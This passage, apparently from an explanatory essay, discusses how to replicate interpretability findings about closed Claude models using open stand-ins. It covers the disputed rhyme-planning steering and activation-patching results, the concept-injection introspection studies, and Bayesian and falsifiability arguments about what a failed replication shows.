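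3. Match the training stage. Chlenski and colleagues found that base versions of Qwen (before training as an assistant) gave log-odds near zero for both true and false questions at every size up to 32 billion parameters, while the assistant versions separated the two. Use an assistant model to stand in for the Claude that customers talk to. For the experiment in which Anthropic steered drawings of faces, which used a base model, a base model is the better choice. If the claim is about refusals or political opinions, treat any other developer's model as a doubtful stand-in.

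4. Match the modality. To test whether a feature responds to photographs, the stand-in must accept images, and it should preferably have learned from images and text in a similar way. The fidelity figures above all come from text, so they don't tell us how well one image model stands in for another.

5. Among the models that are left, prefer one with public tools, because training and labelling a new autoencoder is expensive. Gemma-2-2B has public transcoders, so it is convenient for attribution graphs, but convenience doesn't make up for failing at the task. A larger model without transcoders may still be the better choice for steering or for a simple probe.

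6. Measure the match on prompts like those in the original finding. If the closed model returns log-probabilities, compute prediction and attribution fidelity separately for each correct answer, leave out the question and instructions, and shuffle the attributions to see how much agreement remains by chance. If it returns only text, delete the same parts of the prompt in both models and compare how the answers change. Save the date and the model version.

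7. Repeat the experiment on a second model from another developer. If Llama and Qwen both have the mechanism, it is less likely to be a quirk of one company's training. If only one has it, compare how well each matches the closed model on the prompts from step 6 before deciding which result to trust.

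## Repeating an experiment when its settings were not published

Someone who has chosen a good stand-in still has to work out how the developer ran the original experiment. A paper about a closed model can leave out settings such as steering strength, and outsiders can't recover them by examining the model. The clearest example so far is about rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme word at the line break, before writing the line that ends with it. Several researchers have since looked for this behavior in open models and disagree about what they found.

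### The original experiment

The prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and gives the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku adds "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one word at a time could improvise, starting a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to improvise.

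"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to compute an attribution graph for "rabbit", the last word of a rhyming couplet. In the graph, features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", were active on the newline token between the lines. The paper then tested the effect of suppressing both features and adding a "green" feature from another poem, repeating this intervention at each token in turn. The intervention affected the last word only when it was applied at the newline.

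The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" earlier in the line, and suppressing them changed that wording to fit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with an injected word ("rabbit" or "green") 70% of the time. One published result of injecting "rabbit" ends in "timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

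"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" gives no number for the steering strength in its poem experiments, and refers readers to the companion paper for the general method of choosing strengths. It also doesn't give the probability of "green" before steering.

### Splitting the result into claims

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates three claims in this result: that steering works at a single position; that this position is the line break, well before the rhyme; and that features for the planned word are active there before the model starts the line. The first is compatible with improvisation, since steering just before the rhyme could simply force the model to produce a word. The case for planning therefore depends on the other two.

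The paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026. It covers four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3) and six public transcoders, all run on one consumer graphics card. Jacopin calls it a stress test and not a faithful reproduction, because so much had to change:

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Jacopin |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four open base models |
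| Transcoder | Private, 30 million features | Six public ones, the largest with 2.5 million features |
| Finding features | Tracing back from a word the model wrote | Matching each feature's output vector to words, then grouping by sound |
| Prompt | The model writes the second line | Mostly poems that stop just before the rhyme word |
| Strength | Not given | Eight values from 0.5 to 100 |
| Measure | Probability of a different last word; share of lines ending in the injected word | Probability of the injected word; endings of sampled lines |
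| Breadth | One poem for the position test, 25 for injection | One prompt per full test; 444 prompt-and-feature pairs at a fixed strength |

The method for finding features probably matters most. Jacopin's search finds features that push the model to say a word immediately. It can miss features that represent a word the model will use later, so a failure to steer with the features it finds can't rule out that the model is planning. Jacopin says no tools compute attribution graphs for these transcoders on consumer hardware. But the probe-prompting study of the Dallas prompt used attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, so someone with a larger machine could probably follow Anthropic's method more closely.

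In one test, the third line of a four-line poem ends in "about", and the prompt stops before the last word of the fourth. Jacopin suppresses features for words like "out", adds a feature for "around" at one token, and records the probability that "around" comes next. Repeating this at each token and strength shows where steering works and how well.

### A large ratio and a tiny probability

In all seven pairings of model and transcoder, steering works at one position. In six it is the last token of the prompt, right where the model has to produce the rhyme, and in the seventh it is the token before. Steering at a line break leaves the probability at its baseline. (Two of the seven repeat a model and transcoder with a different rhyme, so there are five distinct pairings.)

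| Model and transcoder | Rhyme | Baseline probability | Best strength | Times baseline | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426K features | -out | $4.8\times10^{-8}$ | 25 | 9,974,880 | 0.482 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524K features | -ee | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ | 25 | 806,260 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16K per layer | -ation | $2.7\times10^{-7}$ | 25 | 33,860 | 0.0091 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20K per layer | -teen | $2.9\times10^{-8}$ | 1 | 157 | $4.5\times10^{-6}$ |
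| Qwen3-1.7B, 20K per layer | -teen | $1.1\times10^{-7}$ | 5 | 16.4 | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20K per layer | -ation | $2.7\times10^{-7}$ | 10 | 5.4 | $1.5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 20K per layer | -ation | $2.1\times10^{-7}$ | 2.5 | 3.8 | $8.2\times10^{-7}$ |

Only the Gemma and Llama pairings reach probabilities that would noticeably change what the model writes. The third row looks impressive as a ratio, but the injected word, "myself", started with a probability of about one in 3.7 million:

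$$p_{\text{steered}} = r\,p_{\text{baseline}} = 33{,}860 \times 2.7\times10^{-7} \approx 0.009$$

After steering, the model would write "myself" about once in 110 attempts. Raising the word's probability from its unsteered baseline to even 0.1 would take a ratio of about 370,000. A word that starts at 5% can't rise more than twentyfold, however well the steering works. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline, and comparing ratios for different words can be misleading. The steered probability alone isn't enough either, because 0.48 would be unremarkable for a word that started at 0.45.

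Steering had a detectable effect in 247 of the 444 pairs in the larger set. In all 247, the effect was strongest at the last token, as it was in the smaller set.

### Random features and random weights

A reviewer of an earlier version pointed out that any vector may have the most effect when added at the last token, because there it can affect the output directly. A vector added earlier has to be carried forward by attention and may lose most of its effect on the way. If so, the position test would reveal a general property of transformers and nothing about rhyme.

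Jacopin tested this on the three pairings with the largest effects by replacing the chosen feature with ten random features from the same layer, and separately with ten random directions of the same length. Most of the random features also had their largest effect at the last token, where each made the word it promotes most strongly more likely. This happened with all ten features on Gemma, nine on Llama and six on Qwen, so the reviewer was largely right about the location.

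The rhyme features had much larger effects than the random features on Gemma and Llama. The highest probability any random feature gave its own word was 0.0000036 on Gemma and 0.0029 on Llama, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the rhyme features. On Qwen, the best random feature reached 0.0023 and the rhyme feature reached 0.009, only about four times as much, so Jacopin doesn't count that pairing as evidence of a specific effect.

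Jacopin had registered a different criterion in advance, that random pushes should raise the target word's probability less than tenfold. Only the Gemma test met it. The target words in the Llama and Qwen tests were common ones ("that" and "myself"), and many random pushes made them 10 to 200 times more likely, though still improbable. Jacopin then switched to absolute probabilities and discloses the change in the paper. The new criterion is better, but Jacopin chose it after the results were in.

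As a control, Jacopin applied the same features to a Gemma model with random weights and to one with the trained weights shuffled within each matrix. The largest ratios were 3.5 with random weights and 99 with shuffled weights, compared with nearly ten million in the trained model. The steering procedure therefore can't produce the effect in a network that has learned nothing. This control can't rule out the reviewer's objection, though, because leverage at the last token comes partly from training.

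The features that Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at the last token in every pairing. Setting an inactive feature to a negative value adds a push away from its word instead of removing existing activity. Anthropic's experiment suppressed features that were active on the newline, and none of Jacopin's pairings repeats that at the position where steering works.

### Testing the line break directly

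If the prompt stops just before the rhyme, the model has nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ran a test in which the prompt ends at the line break and the model writes the whole fourth line. This produced 8,640 lines across four pairings and several conditions. Steering at the line break had a strong effect, but not on the rhyme word. With Gemma's 426K transcoder, "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

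This test also shows how a measure of success can go wrong. On Gemma, 38 of 720 steered lines ended in a word from the "around" rhyme group, against 21 of 720 unsteered ones, which looks like a small success. But steering had already put "around" into most of those lines, and a line that repeats the word counts as a rhyme. Among lines that don't contain "around" at all, the count was 0 with steering and 17 without. (Jacopin added this count after seeing the data.)

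All of these tests rely on features from Jacopin's search, so the search could still be at fault. Activation patching avoids this problem by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems that are identical up to the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme in each poem. The test copies all activations at the line break, in every layer, from one poem into the other, and the model then writes the fourth line.

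The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). Gemma rhymes only about 30% of the time on these prompts, so even a perfect transfer might have changed only a few hundred lines. Eleven is far below that, and Jacopin estimates that the test would have detected an effect in 1.4% of lines. The line-break states of the two poems differed, so they contained the information, but Gemma didn't use it to choose the rhyme. Jacopin could run this test only on Gemma 2 2B, because Llama rarely rhymed on prompts of the required form.

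The patch leaves the last word of the third line in place, and Gemma can attend to it while generating the fourth line. The result is therefore good evidence that this model doesn't depend on the line break for its rhyme. It doesn't show that the model selects the rhyme only at the end of the line, and Jacopin presents improvisation as a possible interpretation.

### What the missing settings changed

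The best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across the pairings. On Qwen3-0.6B with the "-teen" rhyme, the effect was largest at a strength of 1 and declined at higher strengths, so someone who used 25, the best value for Gemma, would have seen a smaller effect. Because Anthropic did not publish the strengths it used, a replicator has to either try a range of them or risk reporting a failure that a different strength would have avoided.

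The choice of feature mattered even more. In the Qwen3-0.6B pairing with 16,000 features per layer, Jacopin first injected the top feature for the rhyme group and got 3.5 times the baseline. Injecting the feature closest to the target word "myself" instead gave 33,860 times the baseline. For the "-teen" rhyme, however, the feature for the broader group worked about three times better than the specific one, so there is no simple rule for choosing. Results based on one hand-picked feature, like the "green" feature in Anthropic's position test, could also vary a lot depending on which feature is chosen.

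Even a published strength could be ambiguous, because researchers use different units. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment set a feature to a multiple of its highest recorded value. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their value on the prompt. Jacopin's number has to multiply the feature's output vector directly, because a multiple of an inactive feature's value is zero.

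Some errors came from the software. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), Jacopin originally claimed to have replicated Anthropic's planning site in two small models. A note added in July 2026 corrects this. The effective site was the last token of the prompt, and the line break has no effect in those models. The code had also read the transcoder's input from the wrong side of the MLP. After the fix, three rhyme features that had seemed active at the last token were exactly zero. Elsewhere, a tokenizer error made the program measure "self" instead of "myself", and a software change lowered one headline probability from 0.777 to 0.687 with the same weights. Jacopin could find these mistakes because the models and transcoders are public.

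### Where the replications disagree

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original study, so this isn't a fully independent check. They distinguish forward planning, in which a representation of a future word causes the model to produce it, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words before it. Their best evidence comes from the choice between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has active features for "accountant" that cause it to output "an". The smallest models always output "a".

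Hanna and Ameisen's results for rhyme are weaker. The larger models' attribution graphs suggest that they start the second line with little planning. Near its end, they attend back to the first line and pick up the sound they need. Hanna and Ameisen then steered at the end of the first line, multiplying the original rhyme features by −3 and features for a new rhyme by 7, values they found by manual search and published. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhyming without steering. But the steered lines led into the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. Jacopin overstates these results in writing that Hanna and Ameisen "reproduce rhyme planning", since they found forward planning in couplets but no strong backward planning.

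In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. This worked at the last word of the first line in all 23 open models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, though less well in two that rhymed poorly. At the newline, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This agrees with Jacopin's finding that the newline has no effect in a much smaller Gemma.

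The disagreement about backward planning probably comes from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the second line must have pointed towards that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt. A model that can look up the rhyme there needs hints in the second line less, so their test could easily miss weak backward planning. Both results could be right if these models do a little backward planning.

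Results for Gemma 2 2B conflict more directly. Jacopin's earlier paper reported that steering with average differences produced the intended rhyme less than 0.5% of the time for each of 20 rhyme groups, but Maar and colleagues got it to work. Jacopin later reran their method on three of their models, using a layer about 80% of the way through each, and found that steering reduced rhyming in one and increased it in another. However, Maar and colleagues had chosen the best layer and position for each model, and the best layers for the last word were typically lower ones. The rerun changed a setting that the original paper had reported, so it is weak evidence against the method.

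### An experiment that could decide

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) comes closest to a deciding experiment. Ma and Rui used activation patching on 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, comparing patches at the last word of the first line with patches at the newline. Patching every layer at the newline changed the rhyme in 67% of samples from Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% from any other model. Patching the last word changed the rhyme in nearly all the models, and did so in 75% of samples from Llama-3.1-70B.

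In Gemma-3-27B, information about the coming rhyme moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a simple classifier could also predict the rhyme from the newline, but patching there had almost no effect. Finding a representation of the rhyme at the newline is therefore not enough to show that the model uses it.

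Given these results, model size alone is unlikely to explain Jacopin's null result. The newline matters in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama-3.1-70B, so something about Gemma's design or training presumably contributes. One difference is that Gemma has separate tokens for the comma and the newline, while Qwen and Llama merge them, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for the patching. Their prompts also included the first few words of the second line, and they scored only the rhyme, so the experiment can't settle the dispute about backward planning. A better version would use first lines that differ only in their last word. It would patch the last word, the newline, or both, and let the model write the whole second line. Patching both matters because Maar and colleagues found that Gemma3 27B still plans well when they block attention to either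 one, and fails only when they block both. An unpatched copy of the model would then fill in the last word of the second line without seeing the first line.

If patching the newline changed the rhyme and the copy also supplied the new rhyme, that model would be planning at the line break, as Lindsey and colleagues describe. If both happened only when patching the last word, Maar and colleagues would be right that the model plans, but it would do so at a different position from Haiku. If patching changed the rhyme but the copy did no better than chance, the result would favour Hanna and Ameisen's account, in which the model looks up the sound near the end of the line.

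Even then, patching couldn't show whether the newline encodes a particular word or only a sound. Lindsey and colleagues claim that Haiku represents the word "rabbit", not just a rhyme with "it". Testing that claim would require a transcoder for a model like Gemma-3-27B and tracing features back from the rhyme word, as Anthropic did.

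## What a failed replication refutes

The replications of the rhyme-planning experiment gave mixed results, and differences in method could explain many of the disagreements. A replication that finds nothing looks easier to interpret. In 2026, an independent researcher repeated another Anthropic experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the largest openly available Llama model. Two Claude models had succeeded in about 20% of trials at their best setting, but Llama succeeded in 0 of 400. The researcher concluded that the ability being tested isn't general to large models with post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

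### Injecting a concept

The experiment tests whether a model can notice a change in its own activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, started with 50 random words. For each word $w$, he recorded a Claude model's activations $a_w$ just before it answered the prompt "Tell me about" that word, and subtracted the average $\bar{a}$ over other words. To inject the concept, he added the resulting vector to the residual stream $h$ at one layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

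$$v_w = a_w - \bar{a}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_w$$

Lindsey steered the model with a vector that doesn't require an autoencoder. He told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued through the answer.

An answer counts as a success if the model says it notices an injected thought, names the right concept, reports the thought before writing the word, and stays coherent. The report must come first because steering makes a model more likely to mention the concept even if it doesn't notice the injection. In one trial, Claude denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then said that something was odd, which it could have worked out by reading its own output.

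Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, met all four criteria in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions. Anthropic first presented the results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* in October 2025.

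Lindsey stresses that failure is still the norm. The 20% is also the highest rate found in a search over layers and strengths, so luck may have raised it a little, and there is no reason to expect the same rate at an arbitrary setting.

### Zero out of 400

The 400 Llama trials consist of 20 trials in each of 20 settings: two concepts ("love" and "all caps"), five strengths and two versions of the prompt. All used layer 84 of 126, to match the depth that worked best in Claude. Lindsey's figure applies to the best setting, so the fair comparison is with one setting at a time. If the true success rate in a setting is 20%, the probability of 20 failures in a row is

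$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

That is fairly strong evidence against a 20% rate for that concept in that setting. It is much weaker evidence about concepts in general, because Lindsey's 20% is an average over 50 words, and he reports that Opus failed to detect some concepts even at strengths that were enough for others.

Consider two extreme ways to get an average of 20%. If Opus had a 20% chance with every word, then 20 trials on each of two words would all fail with probability $0.8^{40}$, or about 1 in 7,500. If instead Opus always succeeded with ten of the words and never with the other 40, then two words picked at random would both be hopeless with probability

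$$\frac{40}{50}\times\frac{39}{49} \approx 0.64$$

In the second case, a model exactly as good as Opus would score zero more than half the time, no matter how many times the researcher repeated each trial. The real situation is probably somewhere between the two cases. Using the same 400 trials to cover all 50 words at eight settings would have been a much better test.

"Love" and "all caps" aren't among the 50 words. Lindsey's "all caps" result is a separate example that he describes as cherry-picked, so it may be unusually easy for Opus but not necessarily for Llama. The researcher also compressed Llama's weights to 8-bit numbers to fit the model on rented hardware, and used different injection code from Anthropic's, either of which could have disrupted the effect.

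Llama's answers are more informative than the count. At low strengths, Llama wrote sensible text that didn't mention the concept. At high strengths, it repeated words like "caps" until the text made no sense, so the injection did affect the model. Lindsey saw both kinds of failure in Claude, with a useful range of strengths between them. The researcher looked for such a range in Llama by trying finer steps in strength and layers 70, 90 and 100, but didn't find one.

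Llama also gave no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. This doesn't strengthen the null result, since a model that always denied detecting anything would also give none.

### The same model at another layer

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the experiment on the same Llama model and on Qwen3-235B, using 821 concepts that included all 50 of Lindsey's. The best layer in Llama was 30, about a quarter of the way through the model. At that layer, Llama claimed to detect a thought in 31.7% of its coherent answers and correctly named the concept in 12.9%. It gave no false alarms in 50 control trials.

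Both rates were much lower in the later layers, with detection falling to 4.3% at layer 70 and naming to 0.7% at layer 80. The researcher who found nothing had tested only layers 70 and above. At a 0.7% success rate, 20 trials in a row would all fail about 87% of the time, and 400 trials would produce fewer than three successes on average. The researcher had reasonably copied the depth that worked in Claude, but that choice probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies.

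Llama's 12.9% success rate isn't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%. Lederman and Mahowald told their grading model to be very lenient, so "cold" counted as a correct answer for "snow". They also excluded incoherent answers from the rate. If half the answers at some setting were incoherent, a 12.9% success rate among the rest would be about 6% of all trials. They didn't require Llama to report the thought before naming it, either. But they averaged over four strengths, while Lindsey reported the best one, so a comparison at Llama's best strength might be more favourable to Llama.

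Lederman and Mahowald also doubt that naming the injected concept correctly shows that a model has recognised it. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, but they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without knowing what it is, and that continued steering then pushes some of them towards the right word. This fits the finding that Qwen's correct words tended to come later in the answer than its wrong ones.

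To test this explanation, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to answer. Detection hardly changed. At layers 50 to 90, Qwen mentioned the concept less often, as they had predicted. But there was no significant difference at layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where they consider detection most credible. This doesn't refute their explanation, because the injection could still have influenced the answer through information stored while Qwen processed the prompt, but the evidence is more mixed than their summary suggests.

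A steered model can also say yes without detecting an injected thought. At many layers, the steered models were as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say that they had, although they had no information about that model. At layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen said it felt hands in 29% of cases, and in 16.3% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen said yes more often to the real question at that setting, so there may still be a genuine effect. But a detection rate alone can mislead, even when trials without steering produce no false alarms.

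### Four measures of one ability

Some researchers look below the model's final answer. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Theia Vogel found in 2025 that smaller models which don't report an injection still give a higher probability to "yes" when one occurs. They did something similar with a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer to see which token it favours there. In trials where Llama and Qwen denied detecting a thought, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times the control level, then fell in the late layers. (An appendix to their paper gives far larger ratios for apparently the same comparison.)

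A later study by Vogel and other colleagues suggests that models keep information about which concept was injected. Lederman and Mahowald object that steering also makes the concept's name more probable, and that the method can't clearly separate this effect from recognition of the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts. Lindsey himself and one of his coauthors on Anthropic's circuit-tracing work helped write it, so it isn't independent of the original study.

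| Study | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Notices the thought before writing the word, names it correctly, stays coherent | About 20% in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at the best setting |
| The 2026 Llama attempt | The same four criteria | 0 of 400 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, detection | Says yes, among coherent answers | Up to 31.7% in Llama and 53.9% in Qwen |
| Lederman and Mahowald, naming | Says yes and names a related concept, among coherent answers | Up to 12.9% in Llama and 13.9% in Qwen |
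| Lederman and Mahowald, logit lens | A higher ratio of "yes" to "no" inside the model than without injection | Often 10 to 1,000 times higher in middle layers |

A model can pass the easier tests in this table and fail the harder ones. If the middle layers carry a strong signal for "yes" but the last layers suppress it, the logit lens would show a large effect even though the model answered "no" every time and scored zero by Lindsey's criteria. A model that detects an injected thought in 30% of trials but always guesses "apple" would also score zero, unless the injected concept was related to apples. The zero from the Llama attempt therefore doesn't contradict positive results on detection or internal probabilities, and those results don't replicate Lindsey's 20%.

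### Three hypotheses about the ability

The Llama attempt was meant to help choose between three hypotheses: the ability comes with size and post-training in any company's models, it depends on something in Anthropic's training, or it appears only in the largest Claude models. Lindsey doesn't set these out, but he warns that his Claude models differ in many ways, which makes it hard to say why some do better.

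Only the first hypothesis leads us to expect success in Llama. A sound null result would therefore count against it, but wouldn't help us choose between the other two, because both are consistent with a failure in Llama. It's also unclear whether Llama is large enough to be a fair comparison, since Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of Opus.

Comparisons within the Claude family give more evidence on the second and third hypotheses. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but among the other models success didn't follow capability closely, which is hard to explain by size alone. Lindsey also tested some base models, which had no post-training, and none had more correct detections than false alarms. Variants post-trained differently, to reduce refusals, sometimes gave many false alarms. These results suggest that post-training matters, as does Macar and colleagues' finding that detection is strongest when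 models take on the assistant character that post-training gives them. But Meta and Alibaba post-train their models too, so this evidence doesn't show that anything unique to Anthropic's post-training is responsible.

*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) tests the effect of training more directly, using DeepSeek-7B, an open model more than fifty times smaller than Llama 405B. After being trained on the task, the model could correctly name an injected concept that it hadn't seen in training. A model therefore doesn't need to be large to have at least part of this ability, provided it is trained for the task. The result doesn't explain how Opus came to have the ability without such training.

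Together, the results favour a limited version of the first hypothesis. Large post-trained models from at least two other companies can sometimes detect that something is wrong, so detection isn't unique to Claude. We don't yet know whether they can meet all four of Lindsey's criteria close to 20% of the time. Someone could find out for Llama by testing Lindsey's 50 words at full precision, starting around layer 30, and applying his grading instructions to every answer, coherent or not.

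### Blaming the difference between models

Even a much better null result on Llama would not refute Anthropic's claim about Opus, because the claim's defenders could say that Opus has the ability and Llama lacks it. They could say the same about any other open model.

Whenever an open model stands in for a closed one, a successful replication depends on three assumptions: the finding is true of the closed model, it carries over to the open one, and the experiment is good enough to detect it there. A failure shows that at least one of these is probably false, but not which. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Nobody can test a hypothesis alone, so a determined defender can always blame a failure on one of the other assumptions.

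This doesn't make failures worthless, but their value depends on how likely success would have been if the finding were true. Let $p$ be a reader's initial belief in the finding. Let $s$ be the probability of success in the stand-in if the finding is true, and $q$ the probability of a false success if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the reader's belief after a failure and after a success:

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-q)}$$

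$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{success}) = \frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)q}$$

Suppose the reader starts with a belief of 0.7 and thinks a false success has a probability of 0.05. These numbers are only illustrations. If a true effect would show up in the stand-in with probability 0.4, then after a failure

$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{failure}) = \frac{0.7\times0.6}{0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.95} \approx 0.60$$

| Probability that a true effect appears in the stand-in | Belief after a failure | Belief after a success |
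|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

When the open model is a mediocre stand-in for the closed one, a successful replication is much more informative than a failed one. If a true claim has a 0.4 chance of replicating, success raises belief in it from 0.7 to 0.95, while failure lowers it only to 0.60. If the chance were 0.9, failure would lower belief much more. That chance is the probability that the open model shares the mechanism, multiplied by the probability that the experiment then finds it. The product is about 0.9 if each probability is 0.95, and about 0.4 if each is 0.63. Checking first that the two models respond to the same parts of a prompt, as in the fidelity studies, can raise the first probability. Trying more layers, strengths and concepts raises the second.

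The Llama attempt is a weak test of the claim that Opus notices injected concepts. It belongs near the top row of the table, where a failure changes almost nothing. It is a better test of the claim that every large post-trained model notices them. That claim already covers Llama, so only the quality of the experiment matters, not whether the ability carries over between models. In the extreme case where Llama could recognise just ten of the 50 words, testing two random words would reveal the ability with probability 0.36. A failure would then lower a belief of 0.7 in the claim to about 0.61, and the late choice of layer makes the test weaker still.

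A success raises belief a lot only if $q$, the probability of a false success, is small. With a biased question or an overgenerous grader, $q$ could be 0.3, and a success at $s = 0.4$ would then raise belief only from 0.7 to 0.76. The questions about hands and the cow help estimate $q$, but they give no reason to worry about a strict test of naming.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence than a single failure if they are independent. At $s = 0.4$, three independent failures would lower belief from 0.7 to about 0.37. But if Llama, Qwen and Gemma all lack the ability because none had Claude's kind of post-training, the second and third failures add little to the first. Testing three very different models is therefore more useful than testing three sizes of the same model.

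Defenders must use the same value of $s$ whether the replication succeeds or fails. If they dismiss a failure as meaningless because Llama is so unlike Claude, they are setting $s$ close to 0.05, the probability of a false success, and a success would have been meaningless too. Asking them to estimate $s$ before the experiment would hold them to one value.

### Stating what would count as failure

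Well before researchers began studying large closed models, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition. They wrote that researchers often don't state a hypothesis that an experiment could contradict, and accept methods without checking that the results reflect how the network works. Appealing pictures make this worse, because people can feel that they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. Leavitt and Morcos also argued that researchers measure too little and run too few experiments on whether explanations help the people they are meant for.

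Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that many methods still produced nearly the same maps. Some maps also looked a lot like the output of a simple edge detector. People found the maps convincing because edges stand out to the human eye, not because the maps revealed what the network had learned.

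Another example is the belief that neurons which respond mainly to one class of image are especially important. Removing such neurons from a trained network can't settle this, since the network learned to work with them present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty for having selective neurons. The networks generally did about as well, and some did better. Outsiders can't run this kind of test on Claude, because it requires retraining the model.

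They also show how to strengthen a vague hypothesis in stages. The same stages work for concept injection:

| Stage | Example from Leavitt and Morcos | A version for concept injection |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Large models are aware of their own states |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons | Some model should sometimes report an injected concept |
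| Average | If selectivity is necessary for accuracy, removing selective neurons should reduce accuracy | Injection should make reports more common than in control trials |
| Strong | The loss should be proportional to selectivity; if groups of neurons matter more, removing a direction shared by many should do more damage | If models recognise the concept, wrong guesses should be related to it; if they detect only an anomaly, wrong guesses should be common default words |

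No result could contradict the very weak version. The weak version is falsifiable in principle, but Morcos and Leavitt (2021), in slides also titled *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, because the researcher may have used the wrong method to look for it. The Llama attempt had this problem. The strong version is better because it includes two competing explanations and specifies which result would favour each. The many wrong guesses of "apple" are then evidence for one of them.

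Lederman and Mahowald gave up one of their conclusions after a test of this kind. At some layers, Qwen had been much more likely to report a thought when asked about itself than when asked about another model. In an earlier version of the paper, they took this to mean that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the question about the other model came in a longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, the reports became rare too, so length could explain the gap. A later test with short prompts still showed some difference, but they no longer put much weight on it.

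A developer can expose a claim about a closed model to the same kind of risk by saying in advance what it expects from open ones. For concept injection, the statement might cover:

- Scope: all post-trained models with more than 100 billion parameters, or only Claude Opus.
- Prediction: at some layer between a fifth and four-fifths of the way through, the model meets all four criteria for at least five of the 50 words.
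- Failure condition: if two of three named open models fall short after a full search over layers and strengths, the developer withdraws the general claim.

These thresholds are invented, and other researchers might prefer different ones. The test would also need fresh trials at the chosen setting, because the best result from a search over many settings can be high by luck. But once the developer has committed to thresholds, it can't dismiss failures on both Llama and Qwen by saying that they aren't Claude, because it knew that when it made the prediction.

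The developer could avoid the risk of being refuted by results on other models by limiting the claim to Claude Opus 4.1. That would be honest, and it is probably right for some findings. But readers should then stop citing the result as evidence about language models in general, and only people with access to Opus could refute it. A developer that wants to make the general claim should accept that failed replications on other models may refute it.

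### What open weights leave unsettled

If researchers can inspect the same model that the original paper studied, they can't blame a failed replication on having used the wrong model. They may still disagree about the explanation, because sometimes two explanations fit the same network equally well.

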